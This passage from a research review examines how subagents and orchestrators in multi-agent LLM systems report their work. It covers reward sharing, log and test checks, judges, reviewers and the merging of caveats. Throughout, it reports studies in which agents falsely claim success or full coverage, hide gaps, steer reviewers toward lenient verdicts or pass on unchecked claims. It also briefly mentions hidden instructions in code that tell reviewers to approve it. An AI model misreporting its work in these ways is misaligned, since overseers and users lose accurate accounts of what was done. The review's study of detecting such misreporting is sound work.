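If subagents respond to rewards, it matters how developers divide the reward for a whole job. Some developers avoid the question by training only the orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes an early example, Puppeteer, which learns which subagent should act next while the subagents stay fixed. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for good results, low cost and workable plans. Fixed subagents can't learn either to conceal failures or to disclose them. A penalty for cost might also teach the orchestrator to ignore warnings, since following them up takes extra work.

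Training every agent on the team's final result can encourage honest reporting, but the incentive is weaker in a large team. If subagent 7 admits that it left four files unopened, the orchestrator can assign them to another agent, the review is more likely to succeed, and every agent shares the reward. *d* would then be negative. Eisenstein and colleagues' helpers learned to hedge under this incentive. In a large team, however, a single report has only a small effect on the result. A subagent that files a misleading report still earns the full reward if the team succeeds anyway, and another agent's mistake can reduce the reward for subagents that reported accurately.

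Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, tested a way of correcting this in teams that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The orchestrator and its subagents were copies of one model, and each subagent's report included its findings, sources and remaining uncertainty. For each training question, the team made four attempts, and each attempt earned a reward only if the final answer was correct. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the average of the four:

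*A* = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation + a tiny constant).

If two attempts succeeded and two failed, *A* would be about +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures. A positive value makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely.

The orchestrator always received the full value of *A*. For the subagents, a separate judge first read each report, the results of that subagent's searches and the correct answer to the question. It labelled the report helpful, neutral or harmful without seeing whether the team had succeeded. Harmful reports had to contain a confident and seriously misleading claim. A cautious report of a failed search counted as neutral, as did an unsupported guess, even a correct one. The label determined how much of the team's result the subagent shared:

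| Report | Team succeeded | Team failed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral, including an honest report of a failed search | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The actual training signal was smaller, because Wu and colleagues divided it among the subagents and reduced its weight over time. But the table shows that a subagent that found nothing does better by saying so than by presenting a wrong answer as established, provided the judge recognises that the answer is wrong.

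Wu and colleagues compared this method with three alternatives on BrowseComp, the set of web-search questions mentioned earlier:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained on examples | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% |
| Orchestrator only | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% |
| Everyone, with the team's result shared equally | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% |
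| Everyone, with credit adjusted for each report | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% |

Sharing the result equally made the reports worse than they were before reinforcement learning. Adjusting the credit improved them, and the team's longest chain of steps was about 24% shorter than with equal sharing. Wu and colleagues think more reliable reports may have reduced the need for corrective searches, but they did not test this.

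The gains in accuracy are less certain. Out of 1,266 questions, the best version answered only about a dozen more correctly than the starting model. The labels in the table also come from the same kind of judge that guided the training, so some of the improvement may reflect reports that suit the judge.

Wu and colleagues' method protects honest reports of failed searches less than it protects useful findings, because such a report still counts against the subagent when the team fails. Teams presumably fail more often when a search has found nothing, so training could gradually discourage these admissions if the judge misses too many false reports. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often subagents admitted to failed searches.

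One remedy would be to count an admission as helpful when the transcript confirms it and the orchestrator can use it to see what work remains. Subagent 7 would then lose nothing for naming its four unopened files, even if the review failed for another reason. A vague warning would count neither for nor against a subagent, so subagents could not protect themselves by attaching one to every report.

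## Checking reports against evidence

A judge can credit subagent 7 for naming its four unopened files only if the transcript confirms that it left them unopened. The orchestrator needs evidence too, especially when a subagent reports no problems at all. The table lists four kinds of check, from the cheapest to the most expensive, with examples from the security review:

| Check | False report it would expose | False report it would miss |
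|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with logged tool calls | "I reviewed all ten files", when the log shows six | "The access check is adequate", from a subagent that read the code and misjudged it |
| Run a test or inspect the result | "I fixed the error message", when it still shows an account number | "I reviewed all ten files", since skipping a file leaves the program unchanged |
| Have a judge read the transcript | "The scanner found nothing", when the scanner timed out | "The server settings restrict access", when the transcript doesn't include the settings |
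| Have a second agent redo the work | "No serious flaws", when a fresh reading finds the exposed card numbers | "No serious flaws", when both agents misread the same code |

### Comparing claims with the log

A program can search the log at almost no cost for the files and commands that a report mentions.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and its report contained four claims. Some claims were not supported by any logged action. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no such command.

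About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug. These are harder to check, because a log can show that an agent edited the right file without showing that the edit worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest looking for an action that verified the outcome and marking the claim if there isn't one.

When a claim names a file or a command, a simple rule can find the matching log entry. For vaguer claims, the researchers used a model, but it accepted too many of them. It found support for 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs found support for 36%. The sample was not representative, so neither figure can be taken as the share of all claims that are true.

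A log check can also pass a call that has the right form but the wrong content. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a valid but wrong argument, such as the wrong city, spoiled two thirds of the tasks that agents would otherwise have completed. Comparing the arguments with the assignment would target these errors. The log may have gaps, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing its completeness against a record that the agent doesn't write. In the security review, that record could be the file server's list of files each subagent opened.

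### Testing the result

A claim can match the log and still be wrong about the delivered version. In one run of *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.5 reported improvements it had written, but the benchmark had selected an earlier version without them. Opening the delivered file would have immediately shown that they were missing.

Programs are good at this kind of inspection. In *OpenComputer* (2026), where agents operated ordinary software, a program that read the exact state of the application agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model acting as judge.

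Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, used a simple program to check announced fixes on AITRAP, a live platform where agents solve problems together. They identified ten claims of a specific change to a specific file, then looked for the new code in that file. They did not find it for four of the ten claims.

All four fixes did exist. Two were in a different file from the one announced, and one was in a file with the right name but in another directory. The fourth was in a file with the announced name, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own failing verdict. The study is therefore better evidence that agents gave wrong or ambiguous locations than that they invented repairs. Finding the code also doesn't prove that a fix works, and Lei and Lei did not run any of it. Another of their checks required the file to have changed at or after the time of the announcement,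 so an honest agent could fail it by finishing the fix before announcing it.

The evidence also covers only ten claims in one system, and a human author of the study operated the account that announced the fixes. Even if the ten were a random sample from a larger set of claims, the failure rate in that set could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Running the code gives stronger evidence, but only if the test covers the right behaviour. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value except true or false in a certain database lookup. The agent added a sensible-looking check and a test for it. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so Django still accepted 1. The project's official test, which the agent had not seen, exposed the mistake.

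Most subtasks don't come with an official test, so the researchers had a model write one for each patch (a set of code changes) and kept only the tests that the original program failed. Patches that still failed their test were defective 82% of the time, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed any code. Only 30% of the patches that passed were correct, which is no better than the overall rate. These percentages come from only about 20 patches, but they are a good reason not to accept work just because it passed one generated test.

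### Having a judge read the transcript

*AgentLens* (2026) points out that an agent can pass an automatic check while relying on a brittle shortcut or skipping a required validation step, and that the transcript will still show this. But a judge has to notice it in a long record that often ends with a confident summary.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't. Some of the data came from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The agents ended each run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program checked the actual result. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent had written "success".

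The admission rate was therefore 24.2%, near the 19.6% in OverclaimBench. This rate covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always wrote "success" when they finished. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

Advani's other source was tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with newer models. False success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the system's state independently, which may explain the difference, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

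Five models, each given five prompts, then judged tau2-bench conversations. The best combination of model and prompt had an AUROC of 0.64 for telling false successes from real ones, and giving the judges the full task requirements did not help. The judges tended to accept confident closing statements, such as a message that a refund had gone through, whether or not they were true. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

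Simple text classifiers did better. They learn from labelled examples which words and phrases are typical of false success, without trying to follow the task. On tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83. On AppWorld, where it used the sequence of tool calls instead of words, it reached 0.95, while the best judge reached 0.54.

The AppWorld comparison is less informative than it looks. Every run was a failure, and the test was to distinguish the runs where the agent wrote "success" from those where it wrote "fail". A perfect judge of whether the task was done would have called them all failures and scored 0.5. An orchestrator can also read the agent's status directly, so it doesn't need to predict it.

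Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of tau2-bench conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These figures exaggerate the gap. Almost half of the judge's test conversations were false successes, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the conversations could have caught at most about 21% of the false successes. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison.

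At that setting, half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell to 0.70 or less when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a simple version recovered to an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83. The classifier recognises the typical style of a false claim and has no access to the facts, so it is better suited to choosing which results to check than to rejecting them.

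Judges are better at spotting a false report when the transcript plainly contradicts it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge could generally identify false claims of success from the agents' tool calls. One agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but the call that sent the email included no attachment.

A judge can also appear to detect faults it cannot see. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs that contained them. It flagged the matching runs without faults just as often, because the text was identical. A developer who tested this judge only on faulty runs would have thought it was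 working.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a judge that only reads what it receives can't obtain missing evidence, and that one solution is to give it tools. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let judges search the web and inspect the files, databases and documents that agents had worked on. With these tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59 to 72 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64 to 77. Both models did better with tools than much stronger models usually did without them, but they still made many mistakes.

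### Having a second agent redo the work

A second agent can find a flaw that the first one read but misjudged. This second check takes about as much work as the original subtask, and how much it helps depends on what the second agent examines.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and had permission to run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs, but it rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. These runs could not show whether the original program worked. An orchestrator should therefore tell a reviewer to run the original work before changing anything.

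The reviewer should also work in a new session, because a model tends to approve its own work when it reviews it in the same conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes giving the new session the finished work without the history of how the model produced it.

A new session doesn't fully solve the problem if the finished work includes a persuasive write-up. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says reviewer subagents gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. But write-ups sometimes convinced them that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had used. Some agents also launched their own reviewers and sometimes gave them instructions that led to much less critical reviews.

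Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what kind of cheating to look for. He once had a model merge several approaches to a task and describe how they differed. One approach involved blatant cheating, but the model did not clearly mention this until he asked, after he had already wasted time on the merged version. These are one user's impressions, but they suggest some simple precautions. The orchestrator can launch the reviewer itself, tell it which shortcuts to look for, and have it inspect the files before it reads the subagent's account.

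Because models from the same family can share blind spots, *The End of Code Review* (2026) recommends several reviewers based on different models. It also warns that the code under review may contain hidden instructions telling the reviewer to approve it.

### Linking claims to their evidence

Checking takes less effort when the checker can go straight from a claim to the evidence for it. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that organises an agent's session in this way:

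1. A program copies the messages, tool calls and results into a set of records, without interpreting them.
2. A separate model groups related records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output or a file that the agent changed.
3. The model then groups the evidence into phases of work, such as inspection or validation, and adds links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

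In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing data, and added a safeguard and a test for it. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the linked record showed which test had covered which behaviour. In the security review, subagent 7's claim to have reviewed ten files would link to records of it reading only six.

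Kim and colleagues presented two case studies but did not measure whether their system helps reviewers find more errors. Only the first layer directly records what happened. The model that builds the other two layers can group records wrongly or add incorrect links, so a reviewer still has to open the underlying record.

Evidence can also go out of date, for instance when someone changes a program after the tests have run. *Assay* (2026) keeps a record of claims about a program and tracks which ones are out of date. Each entry carries a digital signature, and the agent cannot forge entries if the software that runs it holds the signing key.

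### Letting admissions guide the checks

A subagent that admits a fault in its work can make a check much more effective by telling the checker where to look. Guo, Gu and colleagues removed one necessary piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. GPT-4.1 caught 8 of the 15 faults and a small Llama model caught one. When the researchers told the models what was missing, both caught all 15.

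The researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it, but agents can often report what is missing themselves. In the same study, agents' self-reports revealed 19 of the 24 omissions.

The checker should still confirm what the subagent admits. In one study, GPT-4.1 judged real patches using organised but unverified evidence, including lists of what might be missing, and rejected 62% of the correct ones. With the official test results instead, it judged all 122 patches correctly.

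### Estimating the admission rate from a sample

The developer has to check a random sample of unflagged results, as well as the flagged ones, to estimate how many failures subagents leave out of their reports.

Suppose a system runs 10,000 subtasks. Subagents flag 2,750 of them, and checks confirm that 2,400 of those really failed. That leaves 7,250 silent subtasks. If the developer checks *n* of these and finds *k* failures, the estimated number of hidden failures is 7,250*k*/*n*, and the estimated admission rate is

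*a* = 2,400 / (2,400 + 7,250*k*/*n*).

The table shows the results if one in twelve of the checked subtasks has failed. The best estimate of the admission rate is then always 80%, but the 95% confidence intervals get narrower as the sample grows:

| Silent subtasks checked | Failures found | Share of silent subtasks that failed | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2–26% | 56–93% |
| 60 | 5 | 4–18% | 65–90% |
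| 120 | 10 | 5–15% | 69–88% |
| 240 | 20 | 5–13% | 73–86% |
| 480 | 40 | 6–11% | 75–84% |

How large a sample the developer needs depends on the decision. In the earlier cost example, a check was worth doing only if the chance of failure was above 22%. A failure rate that high is still possible after a sample of 24 but unlikely after a sample of 60. The developer could therefore check fewer than 1% of the silent subtasks and reasonably leave the rest unchecked. Comparing two models whose admission rates differ by five percentage points would take a far larger sample, since even 480 checks leave an uncertainty range nine points wide.

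Finding no failures in a small sample doesn't rule out many failures overall. Even if all 60 sampled results were sound, up to about 5% of the silent subtasks, or about 360, could still have failed.

The calculation also assumes that a check always finds a failure if there is one. If the checks found only half of the hidden failures, there would be about 1,200 of them instead of 600, and the admission rate would be 67%. The error is likely to make subagents look more candid than they are, because failures are harder to find when subagents don't admit them. The developer should therefore use the most thorough practical check on the random sample, such as having a different model redo the work, even if it relies on log comparisons for everything else.

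## Combining reports and passing them up

Users of orchestrated systems rarely read what the subagents wrote. The orchestrator can drop a subagent's honest caveat when it merges the reports or when it writes its answer to the user. A developer may therefore get subagents to admit problems more often without the user learning much more.

Suppose subagents disclose 80% of their failures, and the orchestrator keeps 70% of those disclosures when it merges the reports, then includes 70% of those in its final answer. The user hears about 39% of the failures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7). That figure would rise only to 49% if the subagents disclosed everything, but to 80% if the orchestrator passed on everything it received.

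### Requiring and forbidding subagents

In the main OverclaimBench runs, the models could choose whether to use subagents. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Opus 5 in none. To measure the effect of delegation itself, Smyth and colleagues ran the separate delegation experiment mentioned earlier, with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model attempted each of the five jobs 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with them forbidden, for a total of 1,200 runs.

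The prompts differed only in one instruction, which told the agent either to have subagents do substantial parts of the review and combine their findings itself, or to do all the work itself. The agents always complied.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
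| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete, full coverage claimed | 207 (60.5%) | 98 (50.3%) |
| Incomplete, gap unmentioned | 69 (20.2%) | 85 (43.6%) |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

Delegation improved the reviews. Opus 5, for example, reported 95.7% of the planted defects with subagents and 69.7% without them. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report was less likely to include that fact. False claims of full coverage became less common, but the share of reports that omitted the gap without claiming full coverage more than doubled.

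The next table shows how many of each model's incomplete reviews were misleading, meaning that they either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap:

| Model | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 of 74 (60.8%) | 48 of 57 (84.2%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 5 of 6 (83.3%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 57 (64.9%) | 22 of 22 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 58 of 61 (95.1%) | 20 of 22 (90.9%) |
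| GPT-5.6-terra | 70 of 75 (93.3%) | 64 of 64 (100%) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45 of 47 (95.7%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |

For the Claude models combined, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 65% without subagents to 88% with them, too large a change to be chance. The GPT models had little room to get worse, since about 95% of their incomplete reviews were already misleading without subagents.

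The increase doesn't prove that delegating makes a model less candid, because the incomplete reviews in the two groups differed in how much they missed. The averages imply that an incomplete review left about 23% of its files untouched without subagents, but only about 8% with them. Agents may be less inclined to mention a small gap, or less likely to notice it. But Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read almost everything claimed full coverage about as often as agents that had read less than a tenth. So the size of the gap seems to have little effect on outright false claims, though it could still affect omissions.

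Requiring subagents also made a report with no admission of missing work a better sign that the review was complete. Assuming no complete review carried a coverage warning, 52% of the reports without an admission described incomplete reviews when subagents were forbidden, compared with 31% when they were required. This improvement came entirely from the agents finishing more of the work. The downside for users was that only 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews disclosed that part of the work was missing when subagents were required.

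In the controlled experiment, requiring subagents barely changed Sonnet 5's rate of false claims of full coverage and raised Fable 5's from 64.9% to 81.8%. A developer who looked only at ordinary use, as in the main runs, could have reached a different conclusion. There, the two models falsely claimed full coverage in 55.8% of their incomplete reviews when they had delegated and 74.1% when they hadn't. But they chose when to delegate, and did so more on some jobs than others, so the two rates come from different mixes of jobs.

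### Finding where the caveat disappeared

Because the judge did not see what the subagents had told the orchestrator, a gap could have gone unreported for several reasons:

- A subagent left files unopened and didn't say so.
- A subagent disclosed the unopened files, but the orchestrator left the disclosure out of its answer.
- The orchestrator never assigned the files to anyone, so every subagent could truthfully report that it had finished.

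Better requests or training might help with the first cause, and better rules for merging reports might help with the second. For the third, a program could compare the assignments with the full list of files before the work starts.

Researchers could separate these causes using records like those Smyth and colleagues collected. For each incomplete review, they would list the untouched files, find out which subagent was assigned each one, and check whether that subagent disclosed the gap and whether the disclosure appeared in the final answer. This would give the subagents' admission rate, *a*, and the share of admissions that the orchestrator passed on, *r*. If the orchestrator noticed no gaps by itself, the final answer would disclose a share *ar* of the gaps in assigned work. A final disclosure rate of 6% could mean that subagents admitted 6% of gaps and the orchestrator passed on every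 admission, or that they admitted 60% and it passed on a tenth. The OverclaimBench results fit either explanation.

A more controlled test would insert a known caveat into one subagent's report and rerun only the orchestrator. Repeating this with different wording, or with more reports to merge, would show what makes an orchestrator drop a caveat. It would also take little compute, because the subagents wouldn't have to repeat their work.

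### Passing on claims without checking them

An orchestrator can also make a subagent's claim sound more certain than it was. The remark quoted earlier about Opus 5 passing on subagents' claims unverified comes from a review by another model, Claude Mythos 5, in Opus 5's system card. Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves as an orchestrator, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested this problem. It also recommended acknowledging that the automated audit had tested few situations with several agents.

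Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future analyses. Some evidence therefore supports the remark, but the card doesn't show how often Opus 5 passes on unchecked claims.

The earlier system card for Mythos 5 describes an example of this. An Anthropic employee released a software change and asked Mythos 5 to monitor it. When problems appeared, Mythos 5 named an alert as part of the incident, based on a subagent's report. The employee doubted this, and Mythos 5 then recognised that the alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before the change took effect, so the change could not have caused it.

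The subagent's report had included the timing, which was enough to reject the connection, but Mythos 5 repeated the claim without comparing the two times. Later in the same session, after the employee caught another mistake, the model wrote that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail". Models can be wrong about why they made a mistake, but this explanation describes a real risk of summarising, because the detail that casts doubt on a claim is often the easiest to cut.

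Anthropic found this case in a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. It classified 41 of them as cases where the model stated an unverified guess as fact, but did not say how many of the 41 involved subagents. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that the newer Mythos 5.1 still often exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims.

### How agents weigh each other's reports

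An orchestrator also has to decide what to believe when reports disagree. Anthropic's August 2026 study of multi-agent systems includes two relevant experiments.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a simulated world it couldn't see, such as which route to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, each of which reported on part of that world, such as the speed on a certain route. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough that the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the rate of lying was higher, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route decisions stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%.

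An orchestrator often has no such contradictions to notice. In the security review, each subagent reads different files, so no other report would contradict a false one from subagent 7. The orchestrator could create some overlap by also giving each subagent one file from another subagent's share, which would add ten file readings to the original 100. This would catch only mistakes about the shared files, but finding one would give the orchestrator a reason to check the rest of that subagent's work.

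The second experiment tested the opposite problem, in which a group ignores the one member with the decisive information. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Over 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

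The results on these tasks show that agents can fail as a group with information that a single agent could have used correctly. They don't show how often a majority is wrong in ordinary work, because Anthropic designed the tasks so that the shared facts were misleading. An orchestrator can be in the position of the single agent if its subagents send it the relevant facts, but if they send only verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", it can only count votes.

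Copies of one model can also share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. One of Anthropic's experiments shows how alike they can be. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them independently gave their version of the code the same name.

Irrelevant information about a subagent can influence the orchestrator too. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators may trust a subagent because of the model family it appears to belong to, even when other evidence contradicts it.

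According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that agreement is not necessarily evidence, but the models did not reliably act on this without prompting. A developer can put both points in the orchestrator's instructions, though Anthropic did not report how much that would help.

### Rules for merging reports

These failures suggest some practical rules, although no published experiment seems to have tested them together.

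The first is to list unresolved problems separately from the prose. In the report form described earlier, each "unmet" or "unsure" requirement has its own row. A program can copy those rows into a single list of open items, so no model has to summarise them. Each item needs an identifier, the name of the subagent that raised it, a description of what is unresolved, and what would settle it. The original items then stay on the list, whatever the orchestrator includes in its summary.

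The program should add some items itself, such as files that nobody was assigned and subagents that never reported. In OverclaimBench, eight runs with open-weight models initially produced no review. Some ended with a message that work was still under way, and three ended early without a delegated review. An orchestrator should treat a missing report as unfinished work, not as a report of no problems.

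Each item should also keep a link to its evidence, such as a line of code or a log entry. The orchestrator can then read a few relevant lines without loading a whole transcript, which overloaded the context in Garg's session. In the Mythos 5 incident, links to the times of the alert and the release would have made the mistake easy to spot.

When reports conflict, the orchestrator should check the point on which they differ. Suppose two subagents call an access check safe and a third says the answer depends on server settings it hasn't seen. A majority vote would discard the only warning. Looking at the settings would resolve the question, and might show that the first two subagents had assumed the settings were correct.

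A rule stated in advance can settle some conflicts. In one complete OverclaimBench run, Fable 5 had seven subagents read a software team's backlog, and reported that it had treated the most recently dated record as authoritative. This rule works when a newer document replaces an older one, but it would not help when two subagents judge the same code differently.

In another complete run, Fable 5 divided a release check among six subagents and reported that it had then verified every serious finding against the source code. Its final report included all four planted defects. Checks like these prevent an orchestrator from passing on false findings, but they can't reveal a flaw that a subagent missed. The orchestrator should therefore also spend some effort checking reports with no findings.

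Finally, the orchestrator's answer should account for every open item, either by giving evidence of how it was resolved or by telling the user that it remains open. A program can compare the identifiers in the list with those in the draft answer and reject the draft if any are missing. An orchestrator could still mark an item as resolved without doing the work, so the program should also reject any item marked as resolved without evidence, and the developer should check a sample of the other resolved items.

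A long list of minor caveats can hide the important ones, so the agent combining the reports doesn't have to give them all equal space. An open item that affects a conclusion belongs next to that conclusion. For example, if a file is still unread, the agent cannot say in its brief that the review covered the whole repository. Minor items can go in an appendix.

### One caveat, lost and kept

Suppose subagent 7 sends the honest report shown earlier. It names the four files it didn't open and warns that `payment_methods.py` may handle card numbers. The table follows this caveat through two versions of the security review, with invented details:

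| Step | Caveat lost | Caveat kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The orchestrator notes "two minor problems, partial coverage". | A program creates item 7-1, which names the four files and links to the log of opened files. |
| Following up | The orchestrator sees no specific task and moves on. | The orchestrator sends subagent 11 to the four files. It finds the exposed card numbers in `payment_methods.py` but lacks permission to open `webhooks.py`. |
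| Merging the results | The orchestrator writes "ten reviewers examined the repository". | The orchestrator adds the new finding and narrows item 7-1 to `webhooks.py`. |
| Writing the brief | "We reviewed the repository and found no serious flaws." | The first draft omits item 7-1, so the program rejects it. The second draft includes it. |
| What the company learns | Nothing about the unopened files or the card numbers | The program exposes customers' card numbers, and one of the 100 files still needs a review. |

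In the first version, the note "partial coverage" is true but leaves out the file names, so the orchestrator can't tell which files to follow up on. The orchestrator then omits even the word "partial" from its brief. With the second version, the company can fix the card-number flaw and give a subagent permission to read `webhooks.py`.

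## Putting self-reports into products

In the last example, subagent 7's caveat reached the company because a program kept track of it and the orchestrator sent another subagent to the missing files. A developer who builds this into a product has to pay for the extra steps. Users have to read the results, and some may prefer a competitor's agent whose reports look cleaner.

### What ten self-reports cost

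The reports are cheap. Suppose each of ten subagents makes 30 tool calls and ends with a transcript of 50,000 tokens, of which it wrote 10,000. At each call, the model rereads the transcript so far, which averages 25,000 tokens. A prompt cache stores text the model has already processed, which makes rereading it much cheaper. Assume a million tokens cost $3 to read for the first time, $0.30 to read from the cache and $15 to write. Each subagent then writes a 1,000-token self-report, and all ten reports stay in the orchestrator's context for another 20 turns.

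| Step | Read from cache | Read for the first time | Written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subagents do the work | 7,500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | $4.95 |
| They write self-reports | 500,000 | – | 10,000 | $0.30 |
| The orchestrator reads them | 200,000 | 10,000 | – | $0.09 |

The self-reports add $0.39, or about 8%, to the cost if the cache from each subagent's original run is still available. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, a resumed subagent can keep reading that cache. If the cache has expired, reading the ten transcripts costs $1.50 instead of $0.15, and the self-reports add about 35%. Putting the report form in the original assignment avoids the extra reading, because the subagent fills it in as part of its last message.

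The delay is short too. At 50 tokens a second, a self-report takes 20 seconds to write. Claude Code allows 20 subagents at once by default, so all ten could write their reports at the same time. OpenAI's Codex allows six by default, so ten would need two rounds, and the reports would add 40 seconds.

Acting on the reports takes much longer. In the earlier cost example, 30% of subtasks failed, and subagents admitted 80% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound subtasks. An average of 2.75 of the ten results are therefore flagged. Giving each of these to a new subagent would cost about $1.36, more than three times as much as the reports. This second round may take as long as the first, and 96% of jobs would need one if the subtasks are independent. The orchestrator can save some of this time by following up on each report as it arrives.

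Elaborate procedures can do more harm than good. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes software that wouldn't let Opus 4.5 stop until it had worked through an exit checklist, consulted a reviewer, and written a fixed sentence declaring that it had finished thoroughly. The full setup mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it made the work slower and more bloated, and the model sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. With Opus 4.6, Greenblatt thought a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps.

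### When readers stop noticing caveats

A false alarm makes an orchestrator run one unnecessary check, but it can teach a person to ignore the next warning. When failures are rare, most warnings can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. If only 5% of subtasks fail and the other rates stay the same, 100 subtasks produce four real warnings and almost five false ones. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that it is rational for people who monitor networks for attacks to learn to treat a display of mostly false warnings as noise, and that the result is catastrophic when a real warning appears.

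People who review AI-written code may become less attentive in a similar way. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which repeated exposure to agents' pull requests was associated with more approvals and fewer comments on individual lines. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found signs of habituation in reviewers' behaviour, but not the deterioration in the language of their reviews that the literature might predict. Higher approval rates could also reflect better code, so this evidence of fatigue is only suggestive.

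A caveat can even increase trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that readers may take repeated warnings that an answer could be inaccurate as a sign of honesty rather than a reason to check the answer.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) tested how the placement of uncertainty information affects people. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for individual words.

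Highlighting uncertain words made participants agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. Participants who saw uncertainty for each step also checked less on their own, for example by searching the web or opening the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard.

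The displays also differed in design, with a bar for the whole answer, a diagram for the steps, and coloured highlights for the words, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences in results. The reduction in checking is still a warning for developers of orchestrated systems, because a reader who sees a caveat beside each finding may assume that someone has already checked it.

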